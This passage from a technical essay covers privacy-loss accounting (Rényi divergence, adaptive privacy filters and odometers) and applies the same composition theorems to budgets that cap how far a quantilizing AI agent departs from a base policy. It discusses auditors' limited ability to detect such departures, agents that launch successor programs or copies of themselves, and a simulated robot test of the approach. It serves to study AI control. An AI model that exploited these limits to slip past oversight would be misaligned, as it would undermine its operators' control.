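The exact formula is optimal only for someone who knows nothing about each mechanism except its ε and δ. A data holder usually knows the full distribution of the noise and can use it to get a tighter bound. ε and δ summarize Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, poorly because its privacy loss has no upper limit. No finite ε works with δ = 0, and each choice of δ gives a different ε. Mironov points out a similar problem with repeated use of advanced composition, where each application requires another choice of δ and the possible combinations multiply.

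Mironov's solution is to keep track of a different quantity and choose δ only at the end. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for any α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x))^α.

The order α determines how much weight the largest ratios get. Rényi divergence never falls as α rises. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1 and max divergence as α grows without limit. The "gentle" policy for answering complaints has a KL divergence of 0.24 from the clerk's habits, a Rényi divergence of 0.49 at order 2 and 1.28 at order 10, and a max divergence of 1.61.

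At any fixed order, Rényi divergences add up across steps. Suppose the first step has a divergence of at most r₁, and the second has at most r₂ whatever the first output was. Write P₁ and Q₁ for the two distributions of the first output x, and P₂ and Q₂ for those of the second output y given x. Since Q(P/Q)^α is the same as P^α Q^(1−α), the sum for both steps together is

Σₓ P₁(x)^α Q₁(x)^(1−α) × Σ_y P₂(y|x)^α Q₂(y|x)^(1−α).

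The inner sum is at most e^((α−1)r₂) for every x, and the remaining outer sum is at most e^((α−1)r₁). Taking the logarithm of the product and dividing by α − 1 gives a total of at most r₁ + r₂. This bound holds even if the second mechanism depends on the first output, and the parameters add as they do in basic composition.

At the end, the data holder converts the total back to ε and δ. If the total divergence at order α is at most r, the whole series is (ε, δ)-differentially private for

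ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

When outputs come from P, the mean of e^((α−1)Z) is at most e^((α−1)r). By the same rule about positive random variables as before, the loss Z exceeds a level s with probability at most e^((α−1)(r−s)). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for s gives the formula. The formula holds at every order α, so the data holder can try many orders and keep the smallest ε.

Steinke shows that any ε-differentially private mechanism has a Rényi divergence of order α of at most αε²/2. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1, the total is at most α/2. With δ = 10^−6, the conversion gives α/2 + 13.8/(α − 1), which has a minimum of 5.8 at α of about 6.3. This matches Steinke's version of advanced composition because both use the same bound on the same averages.

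Knowing the mechanism gives a tighter bound on the total ε. If all 100 answers come from the Laplace mechanism, Mironov's exact formula for its divergence lowers the total ε to about 5.5. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to a count, the divergence is α/(2σ²). One hundred such counts with σ = 10 also have a total divergence of α/2, and therefore an ε of 5.8. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has a larger standard deviation of about 14.

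Under the αε²/2 bound, each step in a long series uses privacy budget roughly in proportion to the square of its epsilon. One count at ε = 0.5 therefore uses as much as 25 counts at ε = 0.1, whereas under basic composition it would use only as much as five.

A finite Rényi divergence at any order above 1 also rules out an infinite privacy loss, so it excludes the complete breaches that a nonzero δ can allow. It limits how much more likely any rare bad event can become.

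Rényi accounting is now standard for training neural networks on private data, where a program adds noise at each of many steps. Steinke notes that software libraries such as TensorFlow Privacy use it, and that newer numerical methods can get arbitrarily close to the best possible total for known mechanisms. In their simplest form, these calculations assume, as basic composition does, that the data holder fixes the number of steps and each step's loss in advance.

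## Budgets when each step depends on earlier results

An analyst seldom knows at the start how many questions she will ask or how precise each answer must be. She may repeat a surprisingly high count with less noise, or stop early if the data are uninteresting. Either decision breaks the assumption that she fixed the number of steps and their privacy losses in advance.

### Three kinds of adaptivity

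An analyst can use earlier answers to decide which question to ask next, how much privacy loss to allow for it, and when to stop. Standard advanced composition lets only the choice of question depend on earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues began the study of *fully adaptive composition*, in which all three choices can depend on them. In their model, stopping is a special case of choosing the loss, because an analyst who stops in effect sets every later epsilon to zero.

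The restriction comes from the proof of advanced composition, which uses a tail bound with an adjustable parameter t. The best t depends on the sum of the squared epsilons. If the analyst picks her epsilons as she goes, that sum becomes random and may depend on the loss so far, so no value of t chosen beforehand suits every possible outcome.

An analyst can exploit this gap. Suppose she uses randomized response to ask one respondent the same question repeatedly, and tracks the surplus of "yes" answers. If she fixes the number of answers in advance, the total privacy loss exceeds the theorem's bound with probability at most δ. But if she waits until the surplus is unusually large, stops there, and applies the theorem to the number of answers she has collected, the bound can fail with probability well above δ.

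Simple addition still works when an analyst chooses each epsilon after seeing earlier results, because its proof considers each possible list of answers separately. Rogers and colleagues prove that she can add up the epsilons as she goes and stop before the sum exceeds her budget, with the same privacy guarantee as if she had fixed them in advance.

### Filters and odometers

Full adaptivity also makes it unclear how to state a guarantee for the whole analysis. An analyst who keeps asking until some noisy count exceeds a threshold may continue for any number of rounds, so no fixed ε describes her analysis in advance. Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this. In both, Z is the total privacy loss and ε₁, …, εₖ are the losses the analyst declares, one before each step.

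A *privacy filter* has a budget (ε, δ) that the data holder sets at the start. Before each step, it takes the declared losses, including the one for the step about to run, and outputs either "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, for every strategy the analyst might follow,

Pr( |Z| > ε and the filter outputs "continue" ) ≤ δ.

A *privacy odometer* has no budget, only a δ. It computes a number U from the losses declared so far, and it is valid if, for every strategy,

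Pr( |Z| > U(ε₁, …, εₖ) ) ≤ δ.

An odometer reports the privacy loss so far but doesn't prevent further loss. Since the analyst may stop at any moment, the odometer's bound must hold at all moments at once, with a total failure probability of δ. A filter's guarantee has to hold for only one level of loss, which the data holder chooses before the analysis begins. An analysis that runs through a valid filter is (ε, δ)-differentially private as a whole, whatever the analyst does.

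### A filter that matches advanced composition

The filter that Rogers and colleagues built in 2016 grows at the same rate as advanced composition but has larger constants. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully-Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed almost all of the difference. Write V for the sum of the squared epsilons, including that of the next step. If the steps have no deltas of their own, their filter allows the step as long as

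√(2V ln(1/δ)) + V/2 ≤ ε.

With equal epsilons, V is kε², and the left side is Steinke's version of advanced composition. The sharpest mean for each step is ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), and the term V/2 exceeds the sum of these means by only about ε⁴/24 per step, which is negligible for small losses. If the steps have deltas, the data holder splits δ into two parts, uses one in the formula, and stops the analysis before the sum of the steps' deltas exceeds the other.

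The constants can be checked with Rényi divergence. A step with cap εⱼ has a Rényi divergence of order α of at most αεⱼ²/2, whatever came before it. Write Zⱼ for its loss and define

Xₖ = exp( (α − 1) × Σ (Zⱼ − αεⱼ²/2) ),

where the sum runs over the first k steps. X starts at 1. The bound on the divergence means that the expected next value of X is never more than its current value. Such a process can't gain on average from clever timing, so its mean is still at most 1 at whatever moment the analyst stops, provided she decides on the basis of past outputs. The filter ensures that the sum of squares is then no more than some preset V. It follows that

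E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)αV/2),

so the whole analysis has a Rényi divergence of at most αV/2, just as if she had fixed every loss in advance. Converting to ε and δ gives αV/2 + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The best order is α = 1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)/V), and substituting it produces the formula above.

Suppose a health agency sets a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6. An analyst asks for 200 local disease counts, each at ε = 0.01 with noise of standard deviation 141. The last count is far higher than she expected, so she repeats it at ε = 0.1, which reduces the standard deviation to 14. She then returns to ε = 0.01 for the remaining districts.

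| Step | Sum of epsilons | Sum of squares, V | Filter's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 counts at 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.0200 | 0.753 |
| One count at 0.1 | 2.10 | 0.0300 | 0.925 |
| 49 more counts at 0.01 | 2.59 | 0.0349 | 0.999 |
| Another count at 0.01 | 2.60 | 0.0350 | 1.001 (refused) |

The precise count uses as much of V as 100 ordinary counts. After the first 200 counts, the filter would have allowed an epsilon of up to about 0.12 for the repeat. Under simple addition, she would have had to stop after 100 counts, before she reached the surprising one. If she had kept every epsilon at 0.01, the 2016 filter would have allowed 147 counts and the 2023 filter 349. Steinke's theorem also allows 349 when the analyst fixes everything beforehand.

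### Why an odometer costs more

The derivation also shows why odometers can't do as well. The best α depends on V. A filter's V is set in advance, so it can use the best α for that value. An odometer needs a good bound for every V that might arise, and an α that works well for one value of V works poorly for another.

Rogers and colleagues prove that an odometer's bound must be somewhat looser than that of advanced composition. Their proof uses an analyst who waits until her running privacy loss is unusually high. At checkpoints after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 answers, her total comes almost entirely from answers given since the previous checkpoint, so each checkpoint gives her a nearly fresh chance of an unusually high loss. The number of such checkpoints over n rounds grows with log n, and the chance that the bound fails at one of them grows with it. To compensate, the odometer must in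 effect replace δ with δ/log n. The random part of its bound therefore has to be of order √(V ln(log n/δ)), compared with √(V ln(1/δ)) in advanced composition.

In Rogers and colleagues' theorem, n is also the size of the dataset, and the penalty is at most a factor of about √(log log n). Ignoring constants, the penalty is about 37% for a dataset of a million people and δ = 0.05, but only 9% for δ = 10^−6. They consider it unimportant in privacy applications, where δ should be far below 1/n. The penalty would be greater for a user who has to use a larger δ.

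Whitehouse and colleagues offer several odometers with different tradeoffs. One is tuned to a chosen value of V, and another, the "stitched" odometer, is about equally tight at all values of V above a chosen minimum. The table uses their formulas with δ = 10^−6, tuning the first odometer to V = 0.0349 and starting the stitched one at V = 0.0001.

| V | Equivalent number of counts at ε = 0.01 | Advanced composition, fixed in advance | Tuned odometer | Stitched odometer |
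|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 0.0349 | 349 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.8 | 15.1 | 6.7 |

The tuned odometer's bound equals the advanced composition bound at its chosen level and is about three times as large at the other two. The stitched odometer's bound stays within about 17% of advanced composition at all three levels. A data holder who has even a rough idea of the final budget should therefore use a filter or a tuned odometer.

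### Where exact accounting fails

Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that the *natural filter* can fail. Before each step, this filter computes the combined loss of all the steps so far and the next one, using numerical methods that are almost exact, and continues if the loss meets the (ε, δ) budget.

A small example, derived from the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, shows how. Suppose the budget is ε = ln 3 and δ = 0.03, where δ is unrealistically large to keep the arithmetic short. A respondent first answers the coin-tossing survey, which uses up all of ε. The analyst then picks one of two follow-ups. In the *faint repeat*, the respondent answers again and tells the truth 52% of the time. In the *rare disclosure*, she reveals the truth with probability 3% and otherwise says nothing.

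If the analyst commits to either follow-up in advance, the pair exactly meets the budget. The definition requires that P(S) never exceed 3P′(S) by more than 0.03, where P describes a respondent with the trait and P′ one without it. With the faint repeat, the worst case is two "yes" answers. Their probability is 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.39 under P and 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.12 under P′, so the excess is 0.39 − 3 × 0.12 = 0.03. With the rare disclosure, the worst case is that the respondent reveals the trait, which has probability 0.03 under P and zero under P′.

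Suppose the analyst uses the faint repeat after a "yes" and the rare disclosure after a "no". Two "yes" answers still contribute an excess of 0.03. A "no" followed by a disclosure adds 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075, for a total of 0.0375. The natural filter permits both histories because each matches a plan that would have been acceptable in advance. However, the analysis as a whole exceeds its δ by 25%.

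The trick works because neither follow-up is more revealing than the other in every respect. After a "yes", the loss is already at the limit, so even a slight further disclosure can exceed it. After a "no", only a full disclosure can. Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate mechanisms, the natural filter is safe for every budget only if all the analyst's options, including combinations of them, can be ranked from least to most revealing. Gaussian mechanisms can be ranked by a single number. Mechanisms with a pure ε can be too, but one step with a large ε can't always be compared with two steps with smaller ones, so exact accounting for these mechanisms is safe for two steps but can fail at three. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (February 2026) shows that the natural filter can also fail for subsampled Gaussian mechanisms, the standard tool for training neural networks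 privately.

These results leave the simpler filters intact:

| Measure of loss | Filter's rule | Is the filter valid under full adaptivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure ε | Add the epsilons | Yes, at no extra cost |
| Rényi divergence at a fixed order | Add the divergences | Yes, at no extra cost |
| Gaussian differential privacy | Add the squares of its parameter | Yes, at no extra cost |
| (ε, δ) for each step | Whitehouse and colleagues' formula | Yes, at a small extra cost |
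| Exact distribution of the loss | Check the combined distribution against (ε, δ) | Not in general |

Regehr and colleagues also bound how badly the natural filter can fail. For mechanisms whose losses are symmetric between the two datasets, the true guarantee is at worst (χ(ε + 1), χδ), where χ grows in proportion to (log k + log(1 + 1/ε)) × log(1/δ). This growth rate is reassuring, but the bound offers little practical protection. For 1,000 steps with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the expression is about 105, and χ is that number multiplied by an unspecified constant.

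Their alternative, the *residue filter*, tracks the remaining budget. After each step, it sets a new remaining budget so that the step and the new budget combined don't exceed the old one. By induction, no sequence of choices can exceed the original budget. The filters for pure ε and Gaussian privacy already have this form, and the Rényi filter has a close analogue. For Gaussian budgets, Regehr and colleagues use the idea to build a filter that wastes less of the budget on steps whose noise isn't Gaussian.

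### Interleaved questions

Some mechanisms answer a series of questions under one privacy guarantee. The *sparse vector technique*, for example, reports whether each of many noisy counts exceeds a threshold. Each "yes" uses some of the budget, but all the "no" answers together use only a fixed amount. A researcher might query such a mechanism, query another on the same records, and then return to the first with a question based on what she learned. Ordinary composition theorems don't cover this case because they assume that one mechanism finishes before the next begins.

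*Concurrent composition* covers the case where an analyst interleaves questions to several interactive mechanisms. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that interleaving does not increase the total privacy loss if every mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy. For mechanisms with a nonzero δ, their bound was weaker than simple addition of the parameters. Lyu (2022), in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*, closed this gap and extended the result to Rényi divergence, while Vadhan and Zhang independently proved a more general theorem. An analyst who interleaves questions therefore learns no more, in the worst case, than one who finishes with each mechanism before starting the next.

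The mechanisms must run independently for this to hold. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) uses a definition in which they share a dataset but don't communicate, and only the analyst carries information between them. These theorems also require each mechanism's total loss to be fixed in advance. Regehr and colleagues cite a 2023 result that reduces the case with both interleaved questions and adaptively chosen losses to fully adaptive composition, so a valid filter is enough to handle it.

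### What an accountant needs

All of these methods require the analyst to declare a loss before each step. She may base it on earlier outputs, but not on the output she is about to receive. An agent that sets its own optimization strength would have to declare that strength in the same way.

The declaration can list a separate privacy loss for each output instead of a single number. Hartmann, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy accounting εconomics*, give the example of a mechanism that tosses a coin, publishes a noisy count on heads, and publishes nothing on tails. Tails has the same probability on every dataset, so its log ratio is zero and the accountant can deduct nothing from the budget. If the budget covers one noisy count, the analyst can still request one after tails. The product of the ratios stays below e^ε along every path. Hartmann and colleagues checked the proof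 of their composition theorem with Lean, a proof checker. In randomized response, the accountant can't deduct less for a "no", because it has a negative loss for a respondent with the trait but a positive loss of the same size for one without it.

The declared cap on a step's loss must also hold for every possible history of earlier results. Suppose a step has a loss of zero after half of all histories and 0.2 after the other half. Deducting the average, 0.1, from the budget will undercount the loss, because an analyst can arrange to run the step only after histories where the loss is 0.2. The deduction must be 0.2 every time or depend on the history.

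Finally, every use of the data must be recorded. Suppose an analyst looks at the raw records and then chooses ε = 0.1 if a certain patient is among them and ε = 0.01 if not. Every entry in the accountant's log would be accurate, but the log would reveal whether the patient is in the data. A filter's refusals don't leak information this way, because they depend only on losses that the analyst chose from earlier outputs. When many agents share one budget, each must record every step in a common log, because the filter can't count steps that are left out.

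## A composition theorem for mildly optimized decisions

Basic composition applies to any two processes whose probability ratio is capped at each step. A mild optimizer and its base policy are two such processes, so the theorem applies to decisions with few changes.

### From datasets to policies

The table matches each part of a privacy problem with its counterpart in a decision problem.

| Differential privacy | Mildly optimized decisions |
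|---|---|
| Dataset with the person's data | The agent's policy |
| Neighbouring dataset without them | The base policy |
| Query | Decision |
| List of published outputs | History of actions and their results |
| Privacy loss | Log ratio between the agent's and the base policy's probabilities |
| ε for one query | Largest log ratio at one decision, which is ln(1/q) for a q-quantilizer |
| Analyst who chooses the next question | Environment that produces the next situation |
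| Analysis of the published answers | Later effects of the actions |
| Privacy budget | Optimization budget |

*Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy* (2021) already applies composition and post-processing to control. It treats a controller as a mechanism that takes the state of a system as input and outputs a control action. It proves that the losses of two controllers add up and that processing a control action further adds no loss. It compares the output distributions of one controller in two different states, just as differential privacy compares those of one mechanism on two different datasets. An optimization budget instead compares two policies in the same situation.

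A mild optimizer also differs from a data holder in needing a cap in only one direction. The data holder must cap the privacy loss both ways, because an observer can learn as much from an output that someone's data make unlikely as from one that they make likely. With a mild optimizer, the danger is that it makes some harm much more likely than the base policy does, and making the harm less likely is not a problem. A quantilizer may therefore drop most of the clerk's replies altogether.

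A one-way cap still gives some protection against harmful omissions. If the clerk skips checking the customer's receipt 0.1% of the time under the base policy, a 0.1-quantilizer skips it at most 1% of the time. But if the clerk checks only half the time, the cap allows the quantilizer never to check.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent observes a situation o₀ and then makes k decisions. At step i it takes an action aᵢ, and the environment returns a result oᵢ. The history hᵢ is everything that happened before action i. The agent takes action aᵢ with probability Q(aᵢ | hᵢ), the base policy takes it with probability B(aᵢ | hᵢ), and the environment returns oᵢ with probability E(oᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ).

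The theorem assumes that every action's log ratio at step i is at most εᵢ, whatever happened before:

Q(a | hᵢ) ≤ e^(εᵢ) B(a | hᵢ) for every action a and every possible past hᵢ.

Then for every set S of complete histories,

Q(S) ≤ e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ) B(S).

To prove this, write the probability of one complete history h under the agent as a product:

Q(h) = E(o₀) × Q(a₁ | h₁) × E(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × … × Q(aₖ | hₖ) × E(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ).

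The product for the base policy has B in place of Q and exactly the same environment factors. By assumption, replacing each Q(aᵢ | hᵢ) with e^(εᵢ) B(aᵢ | hᵢ) can only raise the product. Collecting the exponentials gives

Q(h) ≤ e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ) B(h).

Summing both sides over all histories in S gives the theorem. Multiplying both sides by a nonnegative cost before summing gives the same bound on expected cost.

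If the agent quantilizes k times with the same q, the factor is q^(−k). For ten complaints at q = 0.1, this is again ten billion, but the theorem does not need the cases to be independent. It still holds if customers talk to each other or if one generous refund brings in three more complaints.

The proof also works if nobody knows how customers behave. The environment's probabilities appear in both products, so they cancel from the ratio. An accountant needs only the probability of each action under the agent and under the base policy. This is a great practical advantage, because the environment is usually the part that designers understand least.

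No factor smaller than q^(−k) covers every event. If no action straddles the cutoff, the probability that all k replies come from the top fraction q is q^k under the clerk and 1 under the quantilizer, so the ratio is exactly q^(−k). For some optimizers, allowing a small probability of failure gives a smaller total, as in advanced composition.

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves the same inequality for agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error on a reward. Its events are violations, at any point in a run, of a safety rule such as "reach the goal before the deadline without touching the hazard". Its proof adds up the probabilities of all the runs that break the rule, as the proof above does for the histories in S.

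The theorem also limits what an outside observer can detect. Suppose an auditor's rule for flagging suspicious histories would flag the clerk 1% of the time. If the agent's total log ratio is at most ln 10, the same rule flags the agent at most 10% of the time. So the auditor can't reliably confirm from a single history that an agent stayed within a small budget. To do that, she needs the probabilities from which the agent chose.

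### What has to stay the same

The environment cancels only if it responds to the agent's actions as it would to the same actions by the base policy. This condition may fail if customers know they are dealing with software, because they might test it for weaknesses in ways they would never try on a human clerk.

Cloete and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for such differences. If the combined probability of an action and its result is at most α times as high as before, the factor for that step is α, whether the change comes from the policy or the environment. Suppose labelling replies as automated makes each possible reaction at most 1.1 times as likely. Over ten replies, the label adds at most 10 × ln 1.1, or about 0.95 nats, and multiplies the bound by about 2.6. If the label provokes reactions that are impossible with a human clerk, no finite bound exists. Cloete and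 colleagues suggest using this version for machines whose physical behaviour differs from what engineers saw in testing.

The description of an action must also include everything that can affect the world. The complaints example has only four kinds of reply. A quantilizer that chooses "refund" and then copies the clerk's usual range of wordings has a log ratio of ln 10, or 2.3. But if the software always uses a sentence that the clerk includes in only one refund out of 1,000, that reply is 10,000 times as likely as under the clerk, and its log ratio is 9.2. An accountant who recorded only the four categories would miss three-quarters of this log ratio. Leaving out timing, attachments or messages to other systems can cause the same error.

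### Letting the agent choose its own q

An agent may want to optimize harder in some cases than in others. The filter for pure ε-differential privacy allows this without weakening the overall guarantee, and the same rule works for decisions. The operators choose a budget D. Before each decision, the agent declares a value of q, which may depend on the past but not on the action it is about to draw. If the sum of ln(1/q) over all decisions so far, including this one, is at most D, the agent quantilizes with that q. Otherwise it must choose a milder (larger) q or follow the base policy.

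This works because each declared q depends only on the past, so it has a definite value at every step of any complete history. The history's probability under the agent is at most its probability under the base policy times the product of the factors 1/q. The rule keeps the product of these factors below e^D on every history, so every event is at most e^D times as likely under the agent as under the base policy.

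Suppose the budget is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The software handles six routine complaints at q = 0.5, which makes the running product 2^6 = 64. It then handles a difficult one at q = 0.1, which raises the product to 640. The software can't use q = 0.5 again, because that would bring the product to 1,280. It can still use q = 0.64, which would bring the product to exactly 1,000, but it would then have to answer as the clerk would.

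Stopping is more complicated here than in privacy. A data holder who runs out of budget stops answering, which reveals nothing new. But if the complaints software switches itself off, customers get no reply, which might never happen under the clerk. The theorem doesn't cover harm from those missing replies unless the base policy would also have failed to reply. So when the budget runs out, someone or something has to carry on with the base policy.

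For optimizers other than quantilizers, the accountant can often deduct less. Only the total log ratio of the actions the agent actually took matters, so the accountant can deduct each action's own log ratio after the agent takes it, as long as the largest possible log ratio fitted into the remaining budget beforehand. The "gentle" policy's largest log ratio is 1.61 nats, for a refund with a voucher. If it sends an explanation, the accountant deducts only 0.29. If it sends a standard apology, which it does half as often as the clerk, the accountant can add 0.69 back.

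Unlike in randomized response, this credit is possible because a mild optimizer's budget counts only one direction. But the agent can't build up credit on average, because its expected deduction is the KL divergence, which is never negative. For the gentle policy, the expected deduction is 0.24 nats per reply. A quantilizer gains nothing from this method when no action straddles the cutoff, because its deduction is then always ln(1/q).

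### Programs and successors

An agent's most important decision may be to start something that keeps acting without it. It might install a program, hire a contractor or build another AI system. The new system may optimize much harder than the agent and make millions of decisions that no accountant records.

Post-processing covers this case. Let F be any later event, such as the new program emptying the retailer's refund account, and let P(F | h) be the probability that F follows the agent's history h. If this probability doesn't depend on whether the agent or the clerk produced the history, then

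Q(F) = Σ Q(h) P(F | h) ≤ e^D Σ B(h) P(F | h) = e^D B(F).

The program's own decisions need no deductions from the budget because they are part of what follows from the history. Suppose a clerk has a one-in-a-million chance of installing a program that empties the account. An agent with a budget of ln 1000 then has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of emptying the account this way, however capable the program is.

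The reference entry *soft optimizer* describes the key idea of quantilization as making an agent less likely to turn itself into a maximizer or build a stronger optimizer. The theorem quantifies this effect and extends it to a series of decisions. It also shows that the protection depends entirely on how rarely the base policy takes such steps. If clerks already pass one complaint in ten to an AI assistant that maximizes ratings, a 0.1-quantilizer may pass on every complaint. The bound still holds, but the base policy's rate of harm already includes any harm the assistant causes.

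The argument fails if the program depends on something that would not exist under the base policy. For instance, if the agent launches a copy of itself, the same command from a clerk may have no effect because there would be no agent to copy. The accountant then has to treat the copy as another optimizer with its own deductions. Any instructions the agent sends to a program after launching it are also new decisions and count against the agent's budget.

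The factor e^D limits good results as well as bad ones. If the base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some great success, an agent with a budget of ln 1000 has at most a one-in-a-million chance. *soft optimizer* raises this as an objection, since a good long-run future may be very improbable if things continue as they are, and a quantilizer's policies would then tend not to reach it. One possible response is to require low impact only within a restricted domain, an idea that Taylor raised in her work on quantilizers and that MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The cap would then apply only to events in that domain, such as payments, and the agent could depart further from ordinary behaviour elsewhere. Its operators would have to be confident that no serious harm could arise outside the domain.

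### The budget as a number of bits

According to an argument from the AI safety forums, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, plus a constant number of extra bits. This gives another way to understand ln(1/q), which is the same quantity as log₂(1/q) but measured in nats. For q = 0.1, it is about 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats.

One step in the argument is that a maximizer with few bits can match a quantilizer. With 6 bits, a maximizer can choose among 64 strategies drawn at random from the base policy by naming a position on the list. The chance that none of them is in the top tenth is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. If any are, the first of these is a fair draw from a 0.1-quantilizer, and the maximizer picks it or something better. For any small q, about three bits beyond log₂(1/q) are enough to make the chance of missing the top fraction q this small.

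The other part shows that a quantilizer can do as well as a maximizer that has only a few bits. A maximizer with n bits can choose among 2^n messages, each of which specifies a strategy. Suppose the base policy follows the best of these strategies with probability at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c. Then the top 2^−(n+c) fraction of the base policy's strategies contains nothing worse than that strategy, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−(n+c) does at least as well as the maximizer.

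The argument's conclusion is that quantilizers are a failure, because researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and were not satisfied. But this conclusion depends on the constant c. If the base policy consists of random computer programs, c is small because every short program has a fair chance of appearing. But c may be enormous if the base policy is a clerk, who would almost never transfer all the retailer's money, while a maximizer connected to the retailer's bank might need only one bit to do so. Each extra bit doubles the factor in the cost guarantee, so a c of 100 would multiply it by about 10^30.

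The number of bits therefore means little unless one knows what the messages can do. If they can only select one of N samples of ordinary behaviour, the chance that the maximizer picks a harmful one is at most the chance that the samples include one, which is at most N times the base policy's rate of harm. This safety guarantee holds even if the maximizer is optimizing for harm.

The bits of successive decisions add up as log ratios do. Ten decisions at q = 0.1 come to 33 bits, enough to pick out one history in ten billion. A budget of ln 1000 is about 10 bits, whether the agent uses them on one decision or spreads them over many. But if a maximizer makes each choice separately, its extra bits add up too. At 6 bits per decision, it uses 60 bits over ten decisions to match the quantilizer's 33. The relative mismatch is worse for very mild steps. A quantilizer with q = 0.9 uses only 0.15 bits,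 but a maximizer must choose among three samples, which takes 1.6 bits, to have a 99.9% chance of matching it. Log ratios are therefore a much more accurate measure than output bits for a long series of slight departures.

### SPoRt, a test in simulation

Cloete and colleagues have tested a bound of this kind in practice. Their system, SPoRt, controls a simulated robot that must reach a goal within a time limit without first hitting a hazard. They first trained a base policy that usually succeeded but still chose its movements fairly randomly. They ran it about 10,000 times and calculated from the number of failures that its failure probability was at most 0.009, with a one-in-ten-million chance that this limit was wrong.

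They then wanted the robot to reach the goal faster. At each step, a neural network proposes a bell-shaped distribution over movements. SPoRt replaces it with the closest bell-shaped distribution, measured by KL divergence, whose probability density is nowhere more than α times that of the base policy. The replacement must have a narrower spread than the base policy, because otherwise the ratio of densities would grow without limit for extreme movements. A base policy with more random variation therefore leaves more room for improvement. The calculation takes milliseconds, and if it fails, the robot can use the base policy instead.

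A run lasts at most T = 21 steps, so the theorem bounds the failure probability by 0.009 × α^21. The researchers tested the system on 1,000 runs at each value of α. The table shows the results for policies trained with the cap in place.

| α | Theorem's limit on failure | Limit calculated from test runs | Mean steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.009 | about 0.025 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.10 | about 0.025 | 13.7 |
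| 100 | none | about 0.025 | 12.0 |

The theorem's bound on the probability of failure reaches 1 near α = 1.25, where the total log ratio over the whole run is about 4.7 nats. The robot gains little speed before that point. At α = 1.12, where the bound is about 10%, the robot is only 2% faster.

The 0.025 in the table is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the share of runs that failed. It was calculated from 1,000 runs, and fewer runs give a looser limit. If Cloete and colleagues used the same confidence level as for the base policy, 0.025 corresponds to about four failures in 1,000 runs and 0.009 to about 45 in 10,000, a failure rate of about 0.4% in both cases. The tests therefore give no sign that the faster policy was less safe, even at α = 100.

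The theorem gives a much higher figure partly because it adds the full α at every step, even though most movements have a ratio well below the cap. For example, a policy that keeps the base policy's average movement and narrows its spread by a fifth has a maximum ratio of 1.25 in one dimension, so its largest log ratio is 0.22, but its mean log ratio is 0.04.

The theorem's bound must also cover the case where every increase in probability goes to movements that lead to failure. Cloete and colleagues describe this as adding artificial probability. Multiplying every movement's probability by 1.25 gives a total of 1.25 instead of 1, and after 21 steps the total is 108. A real policy has a total probability of 1, so it can make some runs 108 times as likely only by making others rarer. Cloete and colleagues write that the bound is exact only when α = 1. This is true of all runs taken together,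 but the bound can be exact for a particular harm, as it is for a quantilizer that refunds every complaint.

How far the true risk falls below the theorem's limit depends on what the reward encourages. Cloete and colleagues also trained a policy only for speed, with no penalty for hitting the hazard, and applied the same caps afterwards. Its measured risk rose steeply as α increased from 1 to 100, and at α = 100 its average path ran straight through the hazard. The policy trained under the cap learned to move more precisely and kept clear of the hazard at the same α. A cap of 100 allowed both behaviours, so distinguishing them required testing for this particular harm.

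The length of the run matters as much as α. The researchers originally allowed 100 steps, and at that length the theorem's bound would reach 1 when α is about 1.05. They reduced the maximum to 21 because most runs finished in about 14. They had also made the robot choose a movement one-tenth as often as the simulator's default, so that each run contained fewer decisions. Both changes made the bound more useful without bringing the robot's behaviour closer to the base policy at each step.

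## How many steps a budget allows and how much they achieve

Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe during a run of decisions, and the operators will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance. The agent may then make any outcome of the run up to a million times as likely as it is under the base policy, which is a budget of ln(10^6), or 13.8 nats. The counts and gains below are calculated from the composition theorems for this budget, not measured.

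### Counting quantilized decisions

A 0.1-quantilizer uses ln 10, or 2.30 nats, each time it acts, so it may act exactly six times. A 0.5-quantilizer uses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and may act 19 times. After 19 actions, the bound on the catastrophe's probability is 2^19 = 524,288 times the base rate, or about 0.05%. A 20th would raise the factor to 1,048,576, just over the limit. A 0.99-quantilizer, which avoids only the lowest-rated 1% of the base policy's actions, may act 1,374 times.

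These counts are correct only if the one-in-a-billion figure is the base policy's risk over the whole run, however long it is. If that figure were the risk per decision, 1,374 decisions would carry a base risk of about 1.4 in a million, and the budget would be only 6.6 nats.

### Why a small δ does not help a quantilizer

Advanced composition improves on simple addition because positive and negative losses mostly cancel. A quantilizer's log ratios cannot cancel, because every action it takes has the same positive log ratio, ln(1/q) (if no action straddles the cutoff). The total after k decisions is therefore always k ln(1/q).

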